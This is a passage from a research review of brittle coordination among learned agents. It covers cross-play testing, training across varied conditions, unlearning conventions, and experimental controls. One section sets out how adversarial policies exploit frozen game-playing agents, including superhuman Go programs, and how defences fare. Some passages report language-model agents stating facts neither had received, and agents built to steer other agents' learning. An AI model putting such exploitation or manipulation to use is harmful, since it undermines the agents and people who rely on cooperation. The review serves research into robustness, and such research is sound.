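Suppose the two vehicles at the blind bend have learned to flash their headlights as they approach. In bright sunlight, neither can see the other's flash. They may do worse than vehicles that never learned the signal, because each has also learned that no flash means an empty road.

A signal can also stop being useful while it remains visible. *When Cooperation Must Change* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with two web caches, servers that keep copies of content close to users. The caches learn to divide the work, so that one keeps an object and the other fetches it from its neighbour when needed. Then a new rule forbids them to share that type of content. The second cache may still go without its own copy because its neighbour has one, even though it can no longer use that copy. Users then wait longer, or the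 second cache has to fetch the object from the original source.

### Teams that beat the opponent they know

*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents in SMAX, a simulator of small battles modelled on the video game StarCraft. Each agent controls one unit and acts on what it can see nearby. Teams trained with two standard methods, MAPPO and QMIX, won nearly every battle against the default opponent, but their win rates collapsed when the researchers changed the opponent's strategy.

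Training against several opponents did not solve the problem. The opponents follow fixed rules, such as whether to attack the closest unit or the weakest. Kim and colleagues combined 63 strategies with three starting distances to get 189 configurations, which they call regimes. They trained teams on 3, 10 or 30 of these and tested them on others. The table gives average win rates in per cent over five types of battle, with eight training runs for each:

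| Training method | 3 regimes: seen / new | 10 regimes: seen / new | 30 regimes: seen / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7 / 66.5 | 53.7 / 19.7 | 53.5 / 17.2 |
| MAPPO with regime inference | 83.3 / 75.2 | 56.4 / 27.0 | 53.6 / 18.2 |
| MAPPO variant trained on worst-case action changes | 42.1 / 34.5 | 31.7 / 1.8 | 46.5 / 9.5 |
| LEICA, the researchers' own method | 94.9 / 89.4 | 76.1 / 55.1 | 63.5 / 33.9 |

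MAPPO teams trained against ten opponents won 53.7% of battles against familiar opponents and 19.7% against new ones. The new opponents were probably harder to beat, which may explain some of this gap. Four of the ten training opponents either never fired or moved at random, while none of the five new ones did. But LEICA teams won 55.1% of battles against the same new opponents, so a better-prepared team could have won far more often than the MAPPO teams did.

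Kim and colleagues also replaced some of the agents' own actions with random ones. Against new opponents, LEICA's win rate fell from 55.1% to 32.0% when each action had a one-in-ten chance of being random, to 12.0% at one in five, and to zero at two in five. Against familiar opponents, MAPPO's win rate fell only from 53.7% to 52.2% at the lowest rate of random actions. These figures combine the effect of each agent's own wasted moves with any confusion those moves caused among its teammates, so they do not show how far errors spread.

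### Fire crews in a new landscape

What a team learns also depends on how demanding its training was. In *Brittle by Design?*, Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026) trained coordinators for a simulated fleet of five seaplanes and five smaller electric aircraft that fight wildfires. Every ten minutes, the coordinator gives each aircraft one of 17 tactics, such as protecting urban areas, and the aircraft picks its own targets to suit that tactic. A mission that goes well scores close to 1. It loses up to one point for damage and another full point if the fire escapes the region.

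One coordinator trained on fires in Palisades, a scenario based on the California fire of January 2025, and another on fires in a hypothetical Pyrenees scenario. A third trained on both at once. Each trained for 150,000 episodes. The researchers then tested all three on 1,000 fires in each scenario and 1,000 on the island of Salamis, where none had trained. For comparison, they tested random tactics and a fixed rule that sent the seaplanes to protect urban areas and the electric aircraft to protect water sources.

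| Coordinator | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Trained in the Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained in both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

The coordinator trained in Palisades contained 98% of fires there but only 6% in the Pyrenees, where it did no better than random tactics and significantly worse than the fixed rule. The coordinator trained in the Pyrenees kept most of its advantage in both of the other places, though it scored 0.029 lower in Palisades than the coordinator trained there. The researchers describe this difference as not significant, but their statistical test gives p = 0.0012.

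Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that the coordinator trained in the harder scenario learned more. In Palisades, even random tactics contained 88% of fires, so a coordinator had few chances to learn which tactics made a difference. This is plausible, but the comparison rests on one coordinator trained in each scenario, and the scenarios also differ in terrain and weather. Testing on thousands of fires shows how much results vary between fires, but it doesn't show how much they would vary if the researchers trained the coordinators again.

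The scenario label in the coordinators' input may also have contributed. A coordinator trained in only one place always received the same label, so a new one in testing could have disrupted its choices even if its tactics suited the new terrain. The Pyrenees coordinator also received a new label and still did well, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Training can be too narrow even within one landscape. The researchers trained another Pyrenees coordinator on fires that always started at the same point. It scored 0.927 on those fires but −0.069 on fires that started elsewhere in the same four square kilometres. Most of this drop came from the other fires being harder, since coordinators trained on varied fires also did well at the fixed point. The effect of the narrow training is better measured by comparing the −0.069 with the ordinary Pyrenees coordinator's score of 0.017 on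 the varied fires.

In this study, a single central policy with complete information about the fire directs all ten aircraft. The results therefore show how narrow training affects a coordinated plan, but not whether separate learners would misread each other in a new landscape.

### Training with errors

One remedy is to train agents with partners that sometimes act at random. d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, recommend this for simulated bidders in auctions such as those for radio spectrum. They warn that learning can end in "brittle equilibria", which depend on perfect coordination built up during training. In one of their algorithms, each bidder's opponents choose a random action 1% of the time during training, but not afterwards. These bidders are competitors, and such close coordination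 between them would probably be illegal collusion, but the same reasoning applies to a team.

In the ten-robot example, the tight plan would still earn slightly more at an error rate of 1%, so training would not favour the tolerant plan. At 2%, the tolerant plan earns more overall, but the team earns a tenth less than it would with the tight plan whenever nobody makes a mistake.

Random errors also differ from a real change in conditions because they usually affect one agent at a time, while a new opponent can mislead the whole team at once. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the MAPPO variant trained on worst-case action changes did worse than ordinary MAPPO against both familiar and new opponents. Since those changes were chosen to be as damaging as possible rather than at random, milder forms of error training might still help.

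### Training in several regimes

The fire study gives good evidence for training under varied conditions. The coordinator trained in both the Palisades and Pyrenees scenarios matched each specialist in the scenario that specialist was trained on, and had the highest average score in Salamis. But a coordinator trained on 75,000 Palisades episodes and then 75,000 Pyrenees episodes averaged 0.467 over the two scenarios, compared with 0.495 for training on both at once. The coordinator trained in sequence may have partly forgotten the first scenario while learning the second.

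Varied training also has to include the kind of change the team will meet. The coordinators had all trained in normal weather, and their average scores in Palisades fell from at least 0.943 to between 0.326 and 0.380 when conditions were hotter, drier and windier. They still did much better than the fixed rule and random tactics, which scored 0.148 and 0.116.

In the battles, MAPPO teams trained against 30 opponents won only 17.2% of the time against new ones. The studies' results may differ because the fire coordinator chooses among general tactics and leaves the details to the aircraft, while the agents in the battles must choose every move themselves with only a partial view.

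### Working out which regime applies

A team could also try to recognise its current conditions and adjust. In MAPPO with regime inference, each agent uses a summary of its observations and actions so far in the battle to estimate what kind of opponent it faces. This raised the win rate against new opponents from 19.7% to 27.0% with ten training regimes, but only from 17.2% to 18.2% with thirty. The agents also need to observe an opponent before they can recognise it, and by then they may have lost units.

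Kim and colleagues conclude that a team can recognise the regime without knowing how to respond to it. Their method, LEICA, therefore also learns how the team's actions affect the opponent's later behaviour. It separates things an action changes directly, such as the team's own positions, from things the opponent mostly controls, such as where its units go. It then estimates how strongly each direct change affects the opponent's next response and gives agents a small extra reward for influential changes. Later in training, the reward shifts towards changes that matter for winning.

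In one comparison with ten training regimes, the win rate against new opponents fell from 56.5% to 28.1% when this extra reward was removed but the inference was kept. Even with the reward, LEICA's standard version won only about a third of battles against new opponents after training on 30 regimes. All the opponents in these battles followed fixed rules, so the results don't show whether the method would work against opponents that learn.

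### Removing a convention can leave none

If developers know that a convention has become unsafe or forbidden, they can try to remove it from a trained team. Wu and colleagues call this strategy unlearning. They describe the convention as a pattern of events, such as one agent blocking a door and another passing through soon afterwards, and try to remove it regardless of which agent plays which part.

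They compared eight ways of doing this in five simulated environments. The simplest is a shield, a filter that blocks the forbidden actions while the team is running. The agents' policies stay the same, so this amounts to testing the original team under a new rule. Four other methods retrain the team to avoid the convention by penalising or restricting it. In three of the environments, the shield and all four retraining methods eliminated the convention, and the team's reward fell to zero:

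| Result | Cooking game | Warehouse | Food collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Convention to remove** | One player cooks and the other delivers | One robot carries while the other gives way | The same two players collect food together |
| **Original team:** convention used / reward | 100% / 216 | 88% / 1.00 | 79% / 0.67 |
| **Shield and four retraining methods** | 0% / 0 | 0% / 0 | 0% / 0 |
| **Deleting past examples of the convention** | 100% / 207 | 75% / 0.88 | 79% / 0.67 |
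| **CARVE, the researchers' own method** | 0% / 109 | 0% / 1.25 | 0% / 0.63 |

Wu and colleagues call this loss a coordination gap. The agents have stopped using the old convention but have not agreed on another. Someone who measured only how often the forbidden pattern occurred would count these teams as successes, because a team that achieves nothing never produces the pattern either.

CARVE is meant to fill this gap with a central teacher, which considers the agents' possible joint actions and favours those that earn a high reward without completing the forbidden pattern. Each agent then learns to imitate its own part of those actions. This kept the reward close to or above its original level in the warehouse and food-collection tasks, but the reward in the cooking task still fell by half.

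The conventions in these tests covered much of what the teams did. The food-collection game had only two players, so the request ruled out all joint collection, and a narrower request might do less damage. In a fourth environment, where robots have to take turns through a narrow passage, the shield cut the team's reward from 47.5 to 29.6, but not to zero. The agents kept proposing forbidden moves and the shield kept blocking them near the passage, so the team made slow progress. CARVE's team used the convention about as rarely as the shielded team in the worst case tested, but it earned 158.2, more than three times the original reward, because the old convention had been limiting what the team could earn.

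## What evidence would show that coordination is brittle?

A team's score can fall after a change of partner or conditions even if its coordination isn't brittle. The new task may be too hard for any team, or each agent may have become worse at its own part. An experimenter needs controls to rule out these causes, because coordination is brittle only if competent agents could have handled the change together.

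### Four controls

Suppose two companies train vehicles for narrow roads, each in daylight and only with its own vehicles as partners. In heavy rain, vehicles from different companies pass each other safely in only 40 of 100 meetings. The experimenter runs more tests in the same rain, with these hypothetical results:

| Test in heavy rain | Safe passes per 100 meetings |
|---|---|
| Vehicles from different companies | 40 |
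| One vehicle and a scripted vehicle that makes room on whichever side it needs | 92 |
| Vehicles from the same company | 85 |
| Vehicles from different companies, both retrained in rain with varied partners | 88 |
| Vehicles from different companies that can agree on a side by radio | 83 |

Each vehicle passes the scripted vehicle 92 times in 100, so it can drive in the rain. The retrained vehicles pass 88 times in 100, so the road is not too difficult for vehicles from different companies to share.

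The experimenter also has to check that individual errors don't explain the fall. Each vehicle makes a mistake in 8 meetings out of 100, so two vehicles can spoil at most 16 meetings, which leaves at least 84 safe passes. Vehicles from the same company reach this minimum, but vehicles from different companies fall 44 passes short of it. The minimum holds whether or not the errors are independent, but it assumes that a vehicle makes no more mistakes with a real partner than with the scripted one.

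When the vehicles agree on a side by radio, most of the fall disappears, which suggests that they had been choosing incompatible sides. However, a radio could also tell each vehicle where the other is, which the rain hides. The experimenter can prevent this by allowing messages only before the vehicles set off. Another option is to let the pair practise together, but agents with frozen policies would not improve even if clashing conventions were the whole problem.

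Chance differences between runs can also look like an effect of coordination. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared configurations of a language-model system that should have performed about equally well. One comparison showed a gap of 18 percentage points with one random seed but not with another. With both seeds combined, no difference was statistically significant, though gaps of up to about 15 points remained possible. An experimenter therefore needs to repeat the test enough times to tell whether a smaller drop in performance after a shift is just noise.

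### Comparing teams with single agents

With language models, researchers usually check competence by giving the whole problem to one agent. *Silo-Bench* (2026) defines the relative cost of coordination as

$$1-\frac{S_k}{S_1},$$

where $S_k$ is the success rate of $k$ agents that each hold part of the information, and $S_1$ is the success rate of a single agent that holds all of it. Teams of two lost 15–49% of the single agent's performance. Teams of 50 lost 80–100% on the two harder levels of task.

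*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 32 tasks chosen so that one model could solve them alone. It then split the information for each task between two copies of the model that could exchange messages. For the weakest models, success fell by about half. In failed conversations, agents more often stated facts that neither had received, or accepted an answer without checking it. Telling the agents to avoid these and two other bad habits recovered part of the loss. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) had already found that models that did well alone on a maze task did worse when paired with an identical copy.

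These studies show that coordination lowers performance, but not that it is brittle, because the researchers did not compare the same teams before and after a shift. An experimenter could add a shift to this design and check whether the team's performance drops more than the single agent's.

Some tasks need two agents, so no solo test is possible. As a control, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) instead had a program take over one side of the information exchange at a time. o3 and GPT-5-mini agents mainly failed by not sending information when another agent asked for it. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agents usually sent it, but lost more performance through poor requests or submissions. The same low team score can therefore have different causes.

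Averages over many tasks can hide where teams fail. In *TeamBench* (2026), teams beat single agents by 0.5 points on average, but this difference changed by 24.7 points between the fifth of tasks with the lowest solo scores and the fifth with the highest. Part of that change may be due to chance. If a single agent is unlucky on a task, its low score can put the task in the lowest group, where the team will then tend to look better by comparison. Researchers can avoid this by using one set of solo runs to group the tasks and another to compare with the teams.

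### Crossing partners with conditions

If the experimenter changes the partner and the conditions together, it is unclear which change caused the fall. A crossed design tests all four combinations. These are hypothetical results for three fleets, in safe passes per 100 meetings:

| Likely cause of the fall | Familiar partner, daylight | New partner, daylight | Familiar partner, rain | New partner, rain | Interaction |
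|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting conventions | 95 | 30 | 90 | 28 | +3 |
| Too little training in rain | 95 | 92 | 35 | 33 | +1 |
| New partners have to see each other to adjust | 95 | 80 | 85 | 40 | −30 |

The interaction is the difference between the result for the last combination and the result expected from adding the effects of the separate changes. In the third fleet, having a new partner reduces passes by 15 in daylight, and rain reduces them by 10 for familiar partners. If these losses added up, 70 passes would remain, but only 40 do. A plausible reason is that two new partners heading for the same side can see each other turn in daylight and correct their course, but in rain they notice too late. Familiar partners already know which side to take. A developer who tested new partners only in daylight, and rain only with familiar partners, would miss most of the loss.

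The size of an interaction between two changes depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a fleet scores 90 under normal conditions, 60 with a new partner, 45 in rain and 30 with both. Adding the two losses predicts a score of 15, so the fleet does better than predicted and the changes interact on an additive scale. But a new partner lowers the score by a third with or without rain, so there is no interaction on a proportional scale. The experimenter should choose the scale in advance. A score that is already close to zero after one change can also hide an interaction, because a second change can't lower it much further.

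Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used this design in a foraging game. The game has two goals, and two agents earn a reward only if both reach the same goal and stay there. All the training methods worked with familiar partners and goal locations. Agents trained in a single setting failed when the goals moved, even if they had trained with varied partners. Agents trained by self-play on many goal locations coped with new locations but did worse with new partners. When both the partners and the locations were new, these self-play agents earned about half as much as agents trained with varied partners in varied locations.

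*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) suggested that training in many environments may be much more effective than training with many partners. The foraging results qualify this earlier result by showing that agents can still form incompatible conventions when their training environments vary. Zhang and colleagues' combined method also scored highest with 73 human partners in Overcooked, a cooking game, though these people played on only two kitchen layouts.

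### Unfamiliar situations or incompatible conventions?

An agent can fail with a new partner because their conventions conflict, or because the partner follows a compatible plan but leads the agent into situations it never practised. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, demonstrate the second problem with a variant of the Cat and Dog game. Alice sees an animal and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, Bob can tell which animal she saw from whether the number is odd or even. The agents therefore need no convention, but those trained in self-play still failed with new partners because Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own partner used. When Bob was trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random, he got a perfect score with every partner.

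Gessler and colleagues then asked how much of the difficulty in Overcooked had the same cause. Two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for every dish they deliver. The researchers recorded situations that arose when separately trained agents played together, and used them as starting points for further self-play. Agents from different runs never trained together, so they could not agree on conventions. The table gives average scores for ten agents per method in the three kitchens where ordinary self-play had left a large gap:

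| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play / cross-play | With added starting points: self-play / cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

Cross-play scores rose sharply in all three kitchens, which means much of the earlier failure came from unfamiliar situations. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing coordination with new partners. But gaps of 71 and 44 points remained in two kitchens, and these could reflect different conventions. The starting points came from games among the same agents that the researchers later paired for the test, so partners from outside that group would be a stricter test.

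In OvercookedV2, a new version of the game, agents see only part of the kitchen, and only some know the recipe. The added starting points helped much less in most of the new kitchens. In one kitchen, an agent could reveal the recipe for a small penalty. Ordinary agents scored 154 there in self-play and −55 in cross-play, while agents trained with the added starting points scored 156 and −17. The agents had learned signals, such as placing an ingredient on a particular counter, that unfamiliar partners could not interpret. Other-Play raised the cross-play score only to 4.

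Another way to detect reliance on conventions is to compare an agent's results with what the explicit information alone would predict. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) did this in Hanabi by calculating how often each card should fail if the player knew only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. Human pairs failed 26.2 percentage points less often, so the players' choices must have carried extra information to their partners. That information need not have depended on an arbitrary code, since a partner who simply hints at playable cards would also make failures less frequent than predicted. The measure can therefore help identify which teams to test with new partners, but those tests are still needed.

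### Estimating the cross-play gap

To estimate the gap between self-play and cross-play, researchers train $S$ agents separately and fill in a table $M$. The entry $M_{ij}$ is the average score when the agent from run $i$ takes the first seat and the agent from run $j$ takes the second. The estimated gap is

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_i M_{ii}-\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}M_{ij}.$$

Every pair of agents should play in both seating orders. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) tested 25 combinations of training runs for each pairing of agent types and found small differences that a single combination had missed. But one type always had the same seat, so these differences could have come from the seats rather than the agents.

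With eight runs, the table has 56 cross-play entries, but they are not independent because they reuse the same runs. If three of the eight agents are weak, 36 of the entries include at least one of them. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, point out that this reuse does not bias the average but makes the usual standard error unreliable. Their solution is to put each run in only one pair, so eight runs give four independent pairs. This requires many training runs, and they used the ordinary formula for their main Hanabi results because a single run took more than 40 hours.

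As with the fire coordinators, more games between the same agents do not show how other training runs would turn out. Experiments with people have the same problem. In the human–AI games that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, two of 228 participants accounted for 53% of the human plays, so they calculated uncertainty by resampling whole participants rather than individual plays. Researchers can resample whole training runs in the same way.

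Cross-play scores also tend to form clusters. In Cat and Dog, two agents with codes earn either 10 or −10 on average, so no pair scores close to 0 even when the mean across pairs is 0. Reports should include the distribution of scores and the share of pairs that fail completely. Small samples can miss a cluster. If one run in five learns an unusual convention, there is a 41% chance that none of four runs will learn it, and a 17% chance that none of eight will.

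The gap between self-play and cross-play scores can depend heavily on a single training setting, so a gap measured at one setting does not describe a training method in general. When Forkel and colleagues gave agents a larger bonus for keeping their choices varied, the average cross-play score in two-player Hanabi rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score stayed at about 24.5.

Researchers often exclude agents with poor self-play scores, because incompetent pairs provide little evidence about coordination. But this can bias the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. In Cat and Dog, a minimum self-play score of 6 would exclude agents that always reveal the animal, which lowers their score to 5, and keep those that use a code and score 10. The filter would remove the agents that do best with strangers. It is safer to test competence with a scripted partner, set the threshold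 in advance, and report results with and without the excluded agents.

### Is it enough to vary the random seed?

Researchers usually change only the random seed between training runs, which may hide clashes between agents from different developers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this for the Other-Play training method in Yokai, a cooperative game. They made 22 implementations by changing details such as the number of network layers, the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule, then trained each with eight seeds to produce 176 policies.

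Half of the implementations averaged less than 5 points in self-play, so the researchers excluded them. Among the other 11, the average cross-play scores were:

| Pairing | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same implementation, different seeds | 4.89 | 4.61–5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75–4.94 |

Wolski and colleagues conclude that varying the seed is a reasonable substitute for varying the implementation in this case. The result is encouraging, but these intervals don't rule out a real difference of about 0.3 points. The interval for different implementations may also be too narrow, because the same runs appear in pairings with ten other implementations.

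Excluding half of the implementations may have made the remaining 11 more alike. They all used one of two similar kinds of network with memory. One research team also made all the variants by changing one base program, while independent developers might interpret the description of Other-Play differently. The study covers only one game and one base training algorithm. It also assumes that all developers agree to use Other-Play, so it does not show what happens when companies choose different coordination methods.

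### When a gap becomes a harm

How much a fall in score matters depends on how severe the failures are. In the first example, 60 of 100 meetings in the rain go wrong. If the vehicles notice that they are blocking each other and one backs up, each failure may delay them by only a minute. If they notice too late in one failure out of 20, there are three collisions per 100 meetings. A test that gives one point for a safe pass and none for anything else would score both cases at 40. Failures in OvercookedV2 also differed in severity. Some mismatched pairs stood still, while others kept delivering the wrong dish, which would waste food in a real kitchen.

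A team can limit the damage if it notices the problem in time and stops. In the failed conversations that Sun and colleagues describe, agents often accepted a wrong answer without recalculating it, so they had no reason to stop. In Cat and Dog, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that a code was arbitrary but used it anyway. Hayler and colleagues add that its partner, GPT-5.2, never considered declining to guess, although declining would have avoided the loss of 10 points.

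The team also needs a safe fallback. Revealing the animal works with any partner, but backing up on a narrow road works only if the other vehicle doesn't also back up and then return at the same moment. A fallback that needs coordination can fail for the same reason as the original plan. A fallback can also waste time when nothing is wrong. If all vehicles slowed to walking pace in the rain and lost two minutes per meeting, 100 meetings would take 200 extra minutes, compared with 60 if vehicles backed up only when blocked. Slowing down is worthwhile if it prevents enough collisions.

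Whether the owner is worse off also depends on the alternatives. A fleet that scores 95 in daylight and 60 in rain has a gap of 35, while one that scores 50 in both has no gap but performs worse in both conditions. The first fleet's owner may still be harmed by relying on the daylight score, for example by sending an ambulance down a narrow road in the rain when a longer route was safer.

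## How can manipulation be told from failed coordination, and do their remedies conflict?

When a vehicle's score falls after it meets vehicles from another company, its owner can't tell from the score alone whether the vehicles failed to coordinate or the others took advantage of it. A crossed design can show that the fall was caused by the new partner rather than, say, rain, but the partner is the cause under both explanations. To separate them, an experimenter has to vary what the partner gains and whether it can react.

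### Replacement and replay

Suppose vehicle A often meets other vehicles at a passage with room for only one. Going first is worth 10 points, giving way is worth 6, and both vehicles get 0 if they block each other. A goes first half the time with vehicles from its own fleet and averages 8, but it averages only 6 with vehicle B, which belongs to another company.

The two vehicles may have different rules for who goes first, so they block each other in a quarter of their meetings. B may instead watch A and edge forward whenever A hesitates, so A always gives way. Or B may never give way, whatever A does.

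The experimenter records both vehicles' scores and then runs two more tests. In the replacement test, A meets a vehicle that is as unfamiliar to it as B but gets no reward for going first. This vehicle might follow an equally strange priority rule, or make B's stops and starts just as often but at random times. In the replay test, A drives against a recording of B's movements from another meeting, which can't react to A. These are hypothetical averages, with A's score first and both vehicles scored on the same scale:

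| Test | Clashing rules | B reacts to A's hesitation | B never gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meets B | 6 / 6 | 6 / 10 | 6 / 10 |
| A meets the replacement | 6 / 6 | 7.6 / 7.6 | 7.6 / 7.6 |
| A meets a recording of B | 6 / 6 | 7.2 / 7.2 | 6 / 10 |

If the rules clash, A does equally badly in every test, so unfamiliarity is enough to explain the drop in its score. If B reacts to A's hesitation, B's gain disappears in the replay because the recording edges forward at the wrong moments. A then recovers most of its score, except in a few meetings where an odd movement leads to a block.

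The recording has to come from a meeting with a different starting position or different random choices. Otherwise A may repeat its earlier actions exactly, and the recording will seem to react to them perfectly. A helpful partner also reacts to A, so its recording will do worse than the real vehicle too. The experimenter should therefore replay vehicles from A's own fleet as a comparison, and check both whether B loses its advantage over A and whether the total falls. Long recordings are the least reliable. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) notes that one different action early in a game can change the opponents' play long afterwards, and a recording leaves this out.

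B may be manipulating A even if its gain survives the replay, because some manipulation works without watching the other agent. The seller's rule in the trading case, "refuse bids below 115", and Deng and colleagues' two-phase schedule both work this way. A vehicle that never gives way may be exploiting A, or its developer may have trained it only on roads where it had priority. Removing the profit, one of the five tests for manipulation, can distinguish between these two explanations.

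Equal losses don't rule out manipulation either. The two LOLA agents that kept crashing in the game of chicken had scores typical of failed coordination, but each was designed to change what the other learned.

### Opponents that create unfamiliar situations

The hardest case to classify is one where an opponent deliberately creates situations its victim never encountered in training. The victim fails because of distribution shift, but the opponent causes that shift and benefits from it.

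Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents of this kind for simulated robots in zero-sum games. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The runner had learned through self-play, and its policy stayed frozen while the adversary trained against it. The adversaries needed less than 3% as many time steps as their victims had trained for. The table gives the blocker's win rate:

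| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against a runner that can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% at most |
| Random or motionless robot | Below 1% | Not reported |

The random and motionless robots serve as a replacement test. They were also unlike anything the runner had met, yet they almost never beat it, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the adversary's success. In a penalty shoot-out, however, they won 30–50% of the time, so part of an adversary's success in that game may come from the victim's general weakness against unfamiliar opponents, or from kickers that miss even without a working goalkeeper.

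The runner does better when the blocker is hidden from it, even though seeing the blocker ought to help. This means that the adversary wins through what the runner sees. Replaying recorded movements would also show whether the adversary has to react to the runner or could win with a fixed sequence.

More capable systems can have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, playing at superhuman strength. The adversaries won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, but they lose to human amateurs.

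Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had added examples of the attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues themselves ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train, and also built a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

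| Defence | Search steps per move by the defended program | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Examples of the attack, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Examples of the attack, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

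The rows involve different adversaries, so they don't show the exact effect of more search. More search did help in some cases. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. But the attacks took little computing power. The adversary that won 91% of games used 6% as much as its victim's training did.

The defences worked well against attacks the programs had already faced. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, but over their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training the defender. They suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Gleave and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they retrained the runner. The original adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but new adversaries then won at least as often as the first one had.

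Other defences depend on conditions that may not hold in practice. According to *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a defence called PATROL works in a zero-sum game with one victim and one attacker, if the defender already knows about the attacker's agent. Most markets and road traffic don't meet these conditions.

Since the attack also worked on the new type of network, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions where its judgement fails. Bob had the same problem with the numbered bulbs his own partner never lit. Self-play can therefore leave an agent open to both manipulation and failed coordination.

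### How the definitions classify adversarial policies

| Definition | Is it manipulation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive and intent | Yes | The adversary's reward depends on the victim's failure, and it would have no need to act this way if the victim were going to fail anyway |
| Covertness | Probably | The original adversary rarely beats a runner that has trained against it |
| Harm against a counterfactual | Yes | The runner loses far more often than to an ordinary opponent |
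| Kenton and colleagues, extended to AI targets | Yes, if movements count as communication | The victim's response benefits the adversary and comes from faulty processing |
| Akbulut and colleagues, extended to AI targets | Outcome harm, process harm arguable | The rules of the game allow the moves |
| Deception in a causal game | Not established | Nobody has identified a false proposition that the victim acts on |
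| Smith and colleagues | No clear class | The adversary uses no argument, false statement or threat |
| Earning more than the Stackelberg value | Yes in Go, if a frozen policy counts as a learner | With each colour equally often, perfect play guarantees only half the games, and the adversary won over 97% |

The last definition also suggests a remedy, since low regret is enough to protect a learner in a zero-sum game. Tseng and colleagues similarly propose defences that update the victim while adversaries are still looking for a weakness. But if a victim updates during use, another agent can teach it.

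### What each remedy costs

Gleave and colleagues' experiments measured this conflict. The runner that couldn't see its opponent was almost immune to the adversary, but it lost 78% of games against an ordinary opponent instead of 47%. A runner retrained only against the adversary forgot how to play against the ordinary opponent. Retraining against both limited the damage, but the ordinary opponent still won 57% of games, up from 48%.

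In a zero-sum game, an agent that ignores its opponent loses more often. In a cooperative game, it gives up joint gains. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, went in the opposite direction and trained an agent to change its partners' behaviour. The training has four steps:

1. Train a population of agents by self-play, so that each follows one fixed convention.
2. Group these agents by how well they play with each other.
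3. Train followers that can adapt to some of the conventions but not all.
4. Train the final agent with both the fixed agents and the followers.

The final agent can't tell at first which kind of partner it has. It learns to try a more valuable convention for a few rounds and to give in if the partner doesn't follow. Sriraman and colleagues compared it with several other methods in three games where each convention had a different value. These are average normalised scores over five training runs, for the better of ConventionPlay's two versions and for whichever rival did best in each case:

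| Game | Fixed partners: best rival / ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best rival / ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the same action, over 20 rounds | 37.4 / 36.6 | 48.1 / 52.6 |
| Meet at one of six landmarks | 56.5 / 60.6 | 53.7 / 66.1 |
| Divide up an assembly job | 44.3 / 44.7 | 14.5 / 53.7 |

Sriraman and colleagues summarize the results as a gain of 10–50% with adaptive partners and a loss of 0–5% with fixed ones. The loss was larger in a version of the assembly job where only some conventions were better than others. There, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners, while the best rival scored 81.3. But no single rival did well with both kinds of partner. In the first game, the rival that scored 48.1 with adaptive partners scored only 29.0 with fixed ones.

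ConventionPlay's losses come from probing. When its partner was fixed on the worst convention, it tried other actions for three to six rounds, while most rivals adopted that convention within one to three. Its advantage disappeared with partners that stopped adapting early. Its large gain in the assembly job came partly from breaking a deadlock in which each agent waits for the other to commit.

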